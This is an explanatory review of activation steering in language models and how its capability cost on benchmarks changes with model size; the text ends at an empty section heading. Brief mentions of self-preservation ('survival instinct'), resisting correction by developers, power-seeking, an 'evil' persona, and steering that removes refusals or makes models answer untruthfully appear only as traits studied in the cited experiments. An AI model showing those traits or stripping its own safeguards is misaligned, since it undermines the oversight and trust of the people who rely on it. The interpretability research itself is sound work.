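# Activation steering and capability benchmarks across language model sizes

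## What steering does to a model and how its cost is measured

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. The model's weights stay unchanged. Researchers have used the technique to make chat models flatter users less, invent fewer facts and refuse more or fewer requests. The same edit can also unintentionally make a model worse at other tasks, such as answering exam questions or doing arithmetic. Published results differ on whether this damage grows, shrinks or stays the same as models get larger, so it is unclear whether trials on small models can predict the damage in large ones.

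### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

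The length of the list, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

Every later layer reads the same sum, so a vector added at layer 13 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer happens to cancel it. Steering therefore needs only one addition to affect everything downstream, but this also makes side effects likely. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many kinds of information have to share the same space. An edit aimed at one behaviour will probably disturb anything else that partly lies along the same direction.

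### Finding a direction and editing along it

A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream associated with a behaviour. The usual recipe takes it from contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted one recording from the other and averaged over all the questions:

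v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ is the activation at the chosen layer for question i with the answer that shows the behaviour, aᵢ⁻ is the activation with the opposite answer, and N is the number of questions. Since the two prompts differ only in the final letter, subtracting their activations cancels most of the question's content. The result is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it, hence the name "difference of means".

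In a simplified example, the stream has three numbers instead of 4,096. If its average is (2.2, 2.6, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1, 1) without it, the steering vector is the difference, (1.2, 1.6, 0). Dividing this vector by its length, 2, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0).

**Activation addition** adds a multiple of the steering vector to the stream:

h' = h + αv

α is the steering coefficient; a positive value strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Suppose a token's activation h is (1, 3, 2). Its component along the unit vector is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3. With α = −2, the edited activation is (−0.2, 1.4, 2), whose component is 1. With α = −5, it is (−2, −1, 2), whose component is −2, so the edit has reversed the component's sign. If v were the original vector of length 2, the same coefficients would move the activation twice as far. A coefficient is therefore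 hard to interpret without the length of the vector it multiplies, and some researchers instead report relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer.

**Directional ablation** removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With v as a unit vector, the formula, given for example in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), is

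h' = h − (h · v)v

For the same token, ablation gives (1, 3, 2) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6, 2), whose component along v is exactly zero. Ablation has no coefficient to set. A second token, (1, 0.5, 4), has a component along v of only 1. Ablation changes it to (0.4, −0.3, 4), whose component is again zero, while addition with α = −2 changes it to (−0.2, −1.1, 4), whose component is −1. Addition shifts every token it is applied to by the same amount, including tokens where the behaviour was never present, but ablation does not change a token whose component along v is already zero.

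**Feature steering** gets its directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Leaving out a constant term, h ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and fⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. To steer, one picks a feature and replaces its activation with a chosen value c:

h' = h + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

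Setting c high turns the feature up, and setting it to zero switches it off. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier example in which turning up one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Zeroing a feature resembles ablation, except that the amount subtracted depends on the feature value the SAE computes from the activation, not on a simple projection. Some implementations replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which also loses whatever the SAE failed to reproduce.

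### Why remove a behaviour this way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinions or preferences. Panickssery and colleagues added a sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. With a coefficient of 2, the model enthusiastically endorsed a user's proposal to eat only dessert at every meal, but with a coefficient of −2 it declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar and fat.

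The same team measured hallucination, which covers inventing unsupported information and going along with a false premise, in Llama 2 13B Chat. On their test questions, the model gave the hallucinating answer an average probability of 0.54. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.42, while a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) against hallucination lowered it to 0.47. Combining the two also gave 0.42, so steering reduced hallucination more than the prompt did, and adding the prompt to steering gave no further reduction.

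Stereotyping is harder to detect, because it often shows only across many answers. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, asked Claude 3 Sonnet to continue a sentence about asking a nurse a question, where the choice of "he" or "she" can reveal an assumption. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, in *Shifting Perspectives*, computed eight steering vectors for different kinds of social bias, such as age, gender and race. They tuned the vectors on BBQ, a question set that tests for such bias, and measured average improvements of 12.8% on BBQ but only 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third.

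A steering vector is quick to make and easy to withdraw, which makes it an attractive alternative to fine-tuning, but only if the model still works afterwards. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to build a vector, while fine-tuning the 7B model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. A developer can also apply a vector only when a separate detector flags a problem, a use that *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) singles out.

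### Capability cost and the usable window

To check whether steering reduces a model's capabilities, researchers run the steered model on standard tests, called benchmarks. Eight of these recur in this literature. The chance score is what a model would get by guessing.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chance score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge and problem-solving in 57 academic and professional subjects | 25% |
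| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options and more reasoning | About 10% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions, chosen for difficulty | About 25% |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense choice of the most plausible continuation of a passage | 25% |
| TriviaQA | Recall of trivia facts, with a written answer | None |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps | None |
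| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | None |
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common human misconceptions | Depends on the format; 50% with two options |

The question format can change the score expected from guessing. Panickssery and colleagues rewrote MMLU questions with two options instead of four, which raised that score to 50%, and they reported the average probability on the correct answer instead of the share of questions answered correctly. TruthfulQA needs separate treatment because it partly measures what steering against hallucination or sycophancy is meant to change. A better TruthfulQA score may be the intended effect, and is little evidence of whether the model kept its other abilities.

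**Capability cost** is the fall in a benchmark score that steering causes, measured against the same model unsteered. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama 2 13B Chat, its score on two-option MMLU fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing would have scored 0.50, so the model lost 6 of its 13 points above chance. A model that starts close to chance can lose only a few points before it reaches chance.

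Capability loss depends heavily on the operating point, meaning the layer and coefficient used for the edit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) notes that too little strength fails to produce the intended behaviour, while too much makes the model's performance collapse. The **usable window** is the range of strengths that change the behaviour while keeping capability loss within a stated limit. The term is meaningless without that limit, since a window that looks wide when a 5-point loss is allowed may vanish when the limit is 1 point.

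*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows one way to measure the window of nonzero steering coefficients that are useful and keep the loss of accuracy within a set budget. Raj tested seven behaviours in four chat models of 7B to 8B parameters, and for each model and behaviour chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most. At that layer he tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A coefficient was acceptable only if, on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget. With a budget of 1 percentage point, none of the coefficients he tried fell in the window for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. With 3 points the window was empty for only one combination, and with 5 points for none. Part of this difference may be statistical, because Raj notes that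 a rule this cautious can reject a harmless edit at 1 point just because the test set is small.

Some experiments report coherence, which is another language model's rating of whether the steered text is fluent and makes sense. A drop in coherence often accompanies lost capability, but a model can write fluent wrong answers, so a coherence rating cannot replace a benchmark score.

### What else changes when a model gets bigger

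In this literature, model size means the number of parameters, which can't be changed without also changing the model's architecture. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a different arrangement of attention. These differences complicate the choice of which layer to steer. Hao and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 15 in Llama 3 8B and at layer 29 in Llama 3 70B. Layer 15 is less than a fifth of the way through the larger model. The best layer also varies among models of similar size. Of the four that Raj compared, Qwen2.5 7B responded best at around two thirds of its depth, while the other three mostly did so a little before the middle.

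Models of different sizes also differ in how they were trained. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) stress in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that even the sizes within one family, Alibaba's Qwen3, are separate training runs, so a trend across them includes any differences in data and training methods. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, can change how strongly a model shows a behaviour before it is steered. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that safety training had already moved their chat models most of the way towards refusal, which would explain why the models were easier to steer away from it than towards it.

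Large and small models also tend to differ in numerical precision. Large models often run with their weights rounded to 8 or even 4 bits to fit in memory, and small ones usually do not. Wu and colleagues found nearly the same steering effect in a 32B model at 8 bits as at 16, so the rounding mattered little, at least for their measure.

### Four views on size and cost

One view is that steering a model to remove a behaviour does little harm to its capabilities at any size. Panickssery and colleagues support this with MMLU scores that mostly moved by a few points under steering. A second view is that larger models withstand steering better. Hao and colleagues found that coherence fell much faster in an 8B model than in a 70B one as they raised the steering strength. A third view is that larger models may be harder to steer without damage. Ali and colleagues found that the effect of their refusal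 vectors shrank from 7B to 70B, and a weaker effect may call for a stronger and more damaging push. A fourth view is that the reported size trends come from the measuring procedure. Wu and colleagues found that steerability appeared to rise with size, but the rise disappeared once they corrected the units, the metric or the operating point.

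## The case that removing a behaviour costs little at any size

A language model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and directional ablation removes only one of them, so it should leave nearly everything else in place. It should also matter less in large models, because their streams are wider. Most measurements of ablation do show little damage, at least on MMLU and in models of up to 32B parameters. Results for activation addition are more mixed, and neither method consistently preserves scores better in larger models.

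### One direction among thousands

Suppose an activation h is a list of d numbers, and u is a direction of length 1 picked at random. Ablation removes the component of h along u, which is h · u. To see how large this is on average, choose d random directions at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of h along them add up to its squared length:

(h · u₁)² + (h · u₂)² + … + (h · u_d)² = |h|²

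Nothing favours one random direction over another, so each has the same average share:

average of (h · u)² = |h|² / d

A random direction carries, on average, 0.024% of an activation's squared length at a width of 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B, and 0.012% at 8,192, as in Llama 2 70B. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 random directions carry more than ten times the average. Removing five random directions at the smaller width would remove only about 0.12% of the squared length.

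These shares are of squared length, which makes the removed component look smaller than it is. Its typical length is 1/√d of the activation's length, or 1.6% for Llama 2 7B (width 4,096) and 1.1% for Llama 2 70B (width 8,192). The 70B model has ten times as many parameters but only twice the width, so the removed component shrinks by only about 30% relative to the activation. Even if the argument is right, a very large increase in size would bring only a modest benefit.

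The weakest step is the assumption that the direction is random. Researchers usually build a behaviour direction from the difference between two sets of activations, so activations vary along it. In the earlier three-number example, the token (1, 3, 2) has a squared length of 14 and a component of 3 along the steering direction. That direction accounts for 9/14, or 64%, of the squared length, while a random direction in three dimensions would account for 33% on average. These numbers are made up, but a real behaviour direction can also exceed the average share because it isn't chosen at random.

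Deleting a component that makes up only 0.024% of the stream's squared length can still have a large effect. Ablation changes behaviour only because later layers respond strongly to the component it removes, even where that component is a tiny part of the stream. Later layers could depend just as heavily on an equally small component when the model does arithmetic.

A wider residual stream does not necessarily have more spare capacity either, because the four-to-one ratio of MLP neurons to stream dimensions that Elhage and colleagues point out is typical of both wide and narrow models.

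The argument applies only to deletion. In activation addition, the experimenter chooses the length of the added vector, so an edit at 10% relative strength is a tenth as long as the residual stream vector whether that vector has 4,096 dimensions or 8,192. Feature steering can also push a feature far beyond its normal value, and it has lowered benchmark scores in both 8B and 70B models.

### Six models with one direction removed

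Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) came close to testing the argument directly in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, though only as a check on a different experiment. They compared three versions of each of six chat models: the original, one with a direction tied to a particular behaviour removed, and one with a random direction removed. Each version answered 1,000 MMLU questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the change from the original in brackets.

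| Model | Original | Behaviour direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | 66.2 (+0.5) | 65.9 (+0.2) |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | 70.1 (+0.7) | 69.7 (+0.3) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 71.3 (+0.1) | 71.4 (+0.2) |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | 65.2 (+0.4) | 64.2 (−0.6) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 76.2 (−0.2) | 76.9 (+0.5) |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | 72.6 (−2.1) | 74.8 (+0.1) |

The largest change is the fall of 2.1 points in Qwen3 32B. Whether it is more than noise depends on the sampling error, the amount by which a score would vary if the researchers had drawn a different set of questions. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

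√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.747 × 0.253/1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 points. Every other change in the table is half that or less.

Two scores are easier to compare when they come from the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both versions of the model. The uncertainty in the difference then depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. Qwen3 32B had a net loss of 21 correct answers. If about 30 answers switched, chance would rarely produce a loss that large. If 200 switched, the standard error would be about √200, or 14 answers, and a net loss of 21 would be unremarkable. Nguyen and colleagues report only the totals, so the loss could be a real effect or chance. It is also the largest of six changes, and chance is more likely to produce a change this large somewhere among six comparisons than in a single one.

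These results are good evidence that ablation does little damage to capabilities, since the five smaller models lost almost nothing and the largest lost little. They do not support the further claim that larger models lose less, because the only noticeable fall came in the largest model. Removing a random direction from that model made no difference, so the fall, if it is real, has to do with the particular direction removed and not with deletion in general. The random-direction scores cannot test the further claim either, because the predicted loss is tiny at one width and half that at another, and 1,000 questions are far too few to tell the two apart.

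MMLU can also miss the effects of removing a random direction. Nguyen and colleagues asked models whether they had meant to give their previous answer, and compared the replies for ordinary answers with those for answers whose opening someone else had written. Llama 3.1 8B said it had meant to give the ordinary answers more often, by 27.6 points. Removing a random direction shrank this gap to 10.9 points, averaged over ten such directions. In Qwen3 14B the gap fell from 41.8 points to −3.1, while in Gemma 3 27B it rose only from 13.1 to 17.6. The random directions left MMLU almost unchanged, so these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction in thousands is too small to matter.

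### Truth directions

A benchmark score only changes when an answer switches between right and wrong. A more sensitive check compares the probabilities that the original and edited models give to each possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the original model's probability for token x, q(x) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If the edit moves a choice between two words from 50:50 to 62:38, the divergence is about 0.03.

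In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) used this measure after removing directions that chat models rely on to judge simple factual statements. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", then removed a truth direction at every layer and token. The edit worked at every size they tried. In five models from 2B to 14B, removing a single direction made 98.6% to 100% of the previously truthful answers untruthful.

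To look for side effects, they ran 200 unrelated requests, such as summarising or rewriting a text, through four of the models. The average divergence was small in all of them:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 0.045 | 9B: 0.031 |
| Qwen | 7B: 0.026 | 14B: 0.038 |

The divergence fell with size in Gemma but rose in Qwen, and the lowest of the four values belongs to a 7B model. The two pairs therefore show no consistent trend with size, although Yu and colleagues describe the divergence as especially low in the larger variants.

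The low values are also partly due to how the team found the directions. They trained each direction to change factual answers while keeping the divergence on general instructions low, and they discarded any with a divergence above 0.1. The experiment therefore shows that, at several model sizes, one can find a truth direction whose removal changes little else, but not how much damage removing an ordinary difference-of-means direction would do.

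In the same work, the team also tried a toxicity direction without that filter. They built it by comparing the activations of a model that wrote toxic text with those of one that did not, and ablating it made the output unintelligible. Removing a single direction can evidently ruin a model, so the small capability losses reported in this literature come partly from researchers choosing directions that pass a test for side effects.

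### Stereotype-linked recommendations

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied a behaviour that a developer might want to remove. Chat models often change their film recommendations when a conversation only hints at the user's race, gender or age, such as by mentioning a holiday or using a piece of slang. The team averaged the difference in activations between conversations with hints and matched conversations without them, then removed the resulting direction at a few layers.

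They also went past exact removal, using

h' = h − α(h · v)v

With α = 1 this is ordinary ablation. With α = 5 the edit is five times as long as the component, so it reverses the component and makes it four times as long. A component of 3, for example, becomes −12. The geometric argument is about a much smaller edit.

Yan and colleagues measured the effect of removal on capability by testing Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B on 500 MMLU questions from five subjects. At exact removal, the largest change was a 0.6-point drop. At five times that strength, Qwen3 8B lost 2.8 points, while the other two models stayed within 0.6 points of their original scores. A single score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the largest drop is uncertain.

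But exact removal did not always change the behaviour much. In Mistral 7B, in conversations with hints about both race and gender, ablating the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped recommendations by only 0.9 points at α = 1, against 16.9 points at α = 5. Mistral's MMLU score changed little at either strength, so this is one of the better examples of a large change in behaviour with little measured loss of capability. Qwen3 8B is a weaker example. In conversations with hints about race and age, exact removal of the race direction lowered race-stereotyped recommendations by 5.9 points, and the largest reduction, 13 points, needed α = 4. Across the three models, the edit produced a significant reduction in only 7 of 18 combinations, even at the best strength for each. Where the behaviour did not change, a small drop in benchmark scores is little evidence that the behaviour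 can be removed without harming capability.

A change in MMLU score may not reflect a change in capability. In one control, an instruction to ignore demographics, without steering, raised Qwen3 8B's score from 63.4% to 73.4%. The team could see no reason why the instruction would improve elementary mathematics, and attributed the gain to a change in prompt format. The gain was more than three times the largest loss they measured from steering.

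All three models have 7B or 8B parameters, so the experiment is evidence that removing a behaviour reduces capability only slightly at that size, but it doesn't show how the loss changes with size.

### When researchers add a vector instead

The claim that steering barely affects capabilities began with activation addition. Panickssery and colleagues tested the claim in 2023 on Llama 2 13B Chat, using 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. They scaled the vectors for seven behaviours to the same length, then steered at layer 14 with coefficients of +1 and −1. The unsteered model scored 0.63 and the steered model scored between 0.57 and 0.65 on a two-option version of the test, where guessing gives 0.50. The researchers concluded that steering had no significant effect on MMLU scores.

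The direction of steering matters here, and the overall range hides it. Adding the vectors left the average score unchanged at 0.63. Subtracting them lowered the score for six of the seven behaviours:

| Behaviour | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Accepting correction from developers | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.65 | 0.61 |
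| Survival instinct | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Subtracting the vector, as someone would to reduce a behaviour, lowered scores most for hallucination and sycophancy, by 6 and 5 points. Across the six behaviours with losses, scores fell by almost 4 points on average, nearly a third of the unsteered model's margin over guessing. The standard error of a single score is at most about 2 points. An unusually lucky unsteered score cannot easily explain the losses, because most scores with the vector added were slightly higher than the unsteered score.

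The coefficients were also moderate. Panickssery and colleagues first tried a wider range, found that larger values made the model's writing worse, and limited the range before running their main tests. They steered the 7B model too but ran MMLU only on the 13B one, so their early result covers only one size, at a mild strength. Removing behaviours also lowered MMLU scores more than the team's summary suggests.

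In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six models from 3B to 32B. They mainly studied how steering affects safety training, and measured capabilities to check that general damage did not explain their results. They used difference-of-means vectors for three traits: preferring immediate rewards, opposing LGBTQ rights and claiming self-awareness. They applied each vector with coefficients of −1.5 and 1.5, which gives six steered scores per model on each benchmark. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

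| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

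Li and colleagues describe performance as virtually unchanged, with the largest change typically below 5%. Two of the six models exceeded that on MMLU. Llama 2 7B Chat lost up to 8.5 points and Qwen2.5 7B gained up to 12.3. Both extremes came from subtracting the self-awareness vector with a coefficient of −1.5.

The drop in Llama 2 7B's scores looks real. All six steered MMLU scores were at least 3.6 points below the unsteered one, and all six TriviaQA scores also fell. In the worst case, the model's margin over guessing on MMLU shrank by about a quarter.

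The gain in Qwen2.5 7B probably has little to do with knowledge. Its unsteered score of 46.1 is 20 points below that of the 3B model in the same family, so the scoring probably missed many correct answers. Steering may then have changed how the model presented its answers, as the extra instruction seems to have done for Qwen3 8B. Because the starting score is so unreliable, a gain or loss from it is weak evidence about capability.

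Other rows that look reassuring also have problems. Gemma 7B scored 22.0 on MMLU in every condition, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no measurable ability to lose. Each of the four Qwen models had exactly the same TriviaQA score in its six steered runs as in its unsteered run. Real steering should change at least a few answers, even if the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Exact ties in all 24 steered runs suggest that the vector did not affect the answers in that test.

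The remaining evidence is the MMLU scores of three Qwen models, which show no steady trend with size. The 3B model lost at most 0.1 points, the 14B model up to 3.2, and the 32B model between 1.3 and 1.6. These losses are small, and the 32B result is the best evidence here that activation addition can cause little capability loss in a fairly large model. Llama 2 7B lost 8.5 points, but this does not show that larger models lose less, because it differs from the Qwen models in more than size. It comes from an older family, and Li and colleagues steered it at layer 14 of 32, a little before the middle, while they steered the Qwen models between about 60% and 75% of the way through. Steering earlier leaves more layers in which the edit can disturb other computations.

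Steering could have large side effects even when MMLU scores fell only slightly. Adding the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, and adding the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer. The vectors also changed how the models handled harmful requests, and in the Qwen family this effect was larger in the bigger models.

### Steering during training

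A dispute over persona vectors, introduced in 2025, concerns a different use of steering. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, such as sycophancy or being "evil". Subtracting such a vector whenever the model runs is steering at inference, the kind discussed so far. The researchers also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the model that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. The vector is removed after training, and the finished model runs without steering.

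The researchers reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. A critic disagreed, citing the results for the evil trait, where a coefficient of 1.0 lowered the trait's score from about 90% to about 50% but also lowered the MMLU score from about 58% to about 50%. If those readings are right, the loss is not small, because reducing the trait's score by a little under half also removed about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing.

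In a preliminary check, the researchers applied preventative steering while training a model on correct answers to medical questions. They used the evil vector with a coefficient of 3.0, which was strong enough to remove the trait completely when they trained on flawed data. The model scored 72.4 on MMLU before training, 68.8 after ordinary training and 72.3 after training with the vector, so steering seems to have prevented the loss. It did not interfere with the medical training, as the rate of mistaken answers fell from 12% to 4% with or without the vector.

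These results do not contradict each other, because the training data differed. Training on correct medical answers does little to make a model evil, so the check mainly shows that a strong vector need not break a model during training. It does not show how much preventative steering harms a model when the data do teach the trait, which is the case the critic raised.

The two uses of steering also need different comparisons. For steering at inference, researchers compare the same model with and without steering. For preventative steering, the fair comparison is between a model trained with the vector and one trained on the same data without it. A good score for the model trained with the vector shows that its training went well, but it is not evidence that the model could keep its abilities while someone edits its activations at every token.

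## The case that larger models withstand steering better

Two teams have each steered an 8B and a 70B Llama model, and in both experiments the 70B model's writing stayed more coherent. These results are the main evidence for the view that larger models withstand steering better. Benchmark scores support it less well. In one experiment the 70B model lost more on MMLU than the 8B model did, and in the other the comparison depends on how one calculates the loss.

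### A wider range of coefficients at 70B

Hao and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from a set of two-option questions about traits such as agreeableness, political bias, honesty and power-seeking. They found the best layer in each model using coefficients of +1 and −1, then tried coefficients from −10 to 10 at that layer. They measured steering's effect by how often the model picked the option showing the trait on held-out questions from the same set.

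In the 8B model, this share rose for coefficients between 0 and +2 and fell for coefficients outside that range. In the 70B model, it rose between 0 and +6. The peak effect was the same in both, and Hao and colleagues describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B one. The threefold stretch could mean that the larger model tolerates three times as much steering, or that a coefficient of 1 has a lower relative strength at 70B. They leave the effect of relative strength to future work.

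Their second test used 540 questions that resemble ordinary user requests. An unsteered Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the trait and for coherence. As the coefficient moved away from zero, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more robust representations and therefore cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Steered activations are unfamiliar because they can lie far from those ordinary text produces.

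They also made cruder vectors, each from a single pair of instructions, such as one to seek control over decisions and one to defer to people. On the two-option questions, these vectors worked badly in the 8B model but moved the 70B model in the intended direction, as one might expect if the larger model represents the traits more cleanly.

The coherence result is weaker evidence than it appears. On the 540 questions, the vectors made no obvious difference to the traits at either model size, so the test measured how coherent each model's text remained under steering that did not obviously change the traits. The larger of the two models tested was also the judge, and it may have favoured text like its own. Hao and colleagues did not check whether a language model could stand in for human raters on these tasks.

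They also cite, as a sign that the larger model is more robust, that the peak effect varied less across traits at 70B (a standard deviation of 9.5 points) than at 8B (10.1 points). With about ten traits, each standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a quarter, so this difference is not evidence of greater robustness.

### MMLU at a coefficient of +2

Hao and colleagues also ran both models on MMLU with a coefficient of +2, using vectors built from different numbers of examples. The table gives the average change in score as a percentage of the unsteered model's score.

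| Examples per vector | Change at 8B | Change at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 8 | +3.3 | −12.4 |
| 13 | +3.6 | −9.3 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 34 | +3.4 | −8.4 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

Negative numbers here are losses, although the original heading, "degradation", would normally mean that positive numbers are. According to the accompanying text, 89 examples were best for the 8B model and 55 were best for the 70B model, and those entries, +3.7 and −7.4, are the highest for each model.

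The 70B model did worse at every number of examples. With 55 to 89 examples per vector, the 8B model scored 3% to 4% above its baseline and the 70B model 7% to 8% below. This is the opposite of the paper's headline claim, and the difference in relative steering strength makes it harder to explain. A coefficient of +2 is the top of the 8B model's working range but only a third of the way up the 70B model's, so steering should have disrupted the larger model less.

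The vectors built from one example are also awkward for the idea of robust representations. Let μ be the vector that unlimited examples would give, and s² the average squared distance between μ and a vector from a single example. A vector averaged over n examples then has

average |v|² = |μ|² + s²/n

When the steering vector is computed from a single pair of prompts (n = 1), it is longest and contains the most noise from accidental differences between the two prompts. A model with more robust representations should tolerate this noise better, but the 70B model lost 60% of its score, compared with 31% for the 8B model.

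Sampling error could account for the gain at 8B but less easily for the loss at 70B. The researchers used MMLU's development questions, which number only five for each of 57 subjects, or 285 in total, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). If the unsteered scores were about 65% at 8B and 80% at 70B, their standard errors would be 2.8 and 2.4 points. The 3.7% gain at 8B would then be 2.4 points, less than one standard error, while the 8.4% loss at 70B would be 6.7 points, or about 2.8 standard errors.

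Some of that loss may come from the choice of layer rather than the model's size. Steering at layer 29 of 80 leaves 51 later layers for the edit to disturb, while steering at layer 15 of 32 leaves 17. A change in answer format could also have affected either score. Even so, the experiment shows that the 70B model wrote fluently over a wider range of coefficients, but gives no evidence that it kept more of its knowledge.

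### Auto Steer at two sizes

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two sizes using feature steering. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a written description of a behaviour into an edit. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that separate them, and picks a value for each feature.

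The team wrote 14 descriptions, including "funny", "professional and formal" and "misleading and ambiguous", and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. All 14 were meant to add a behaviour, whereas safety applications usually aim to remove one. Each model answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and reasoned in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each response on five-point scales for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour. For comparison, the team also put the description in the prompt, with and without Auto Steer.

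| Model and condition | Accuracy | Coherence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, control | 64.1% | 4.57 | 2.78 |
| 8B, prompt | 66.2% | 4.62 | 2.98 |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| 8B, both | 52.9% | 2.52 | 3.86 |
| 70B, control | 85.5% | 4.95 | 3.09 |
| 70B, prompt | 86.9% | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 | 3.57 |
| 70B, both | 79.0% | 4.41 | 3.33 |

The paper's abstract uses prompting as the baseline for Auto Steer, and the losses against it are 19.9 points at 8B and 13.5 at 70B. The unsteered control is the better baseline for measuring lost capability, and against that the losses are 17.8 and 12.1 points.

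The larger model's clearest advantage is in coherence, which fell by 2.3 points at 8B and 1.1 at 70B, with both models starting near the top of the scale. The lower coherence probably also reduced the 8B model's accuracy score directly. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the tag that marks the final answer, and such responses were usually incoherent. Some of the measured loss in accuracy may therefore come from failing to give an answer rather than not knowing it.

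### The same loss on four scales

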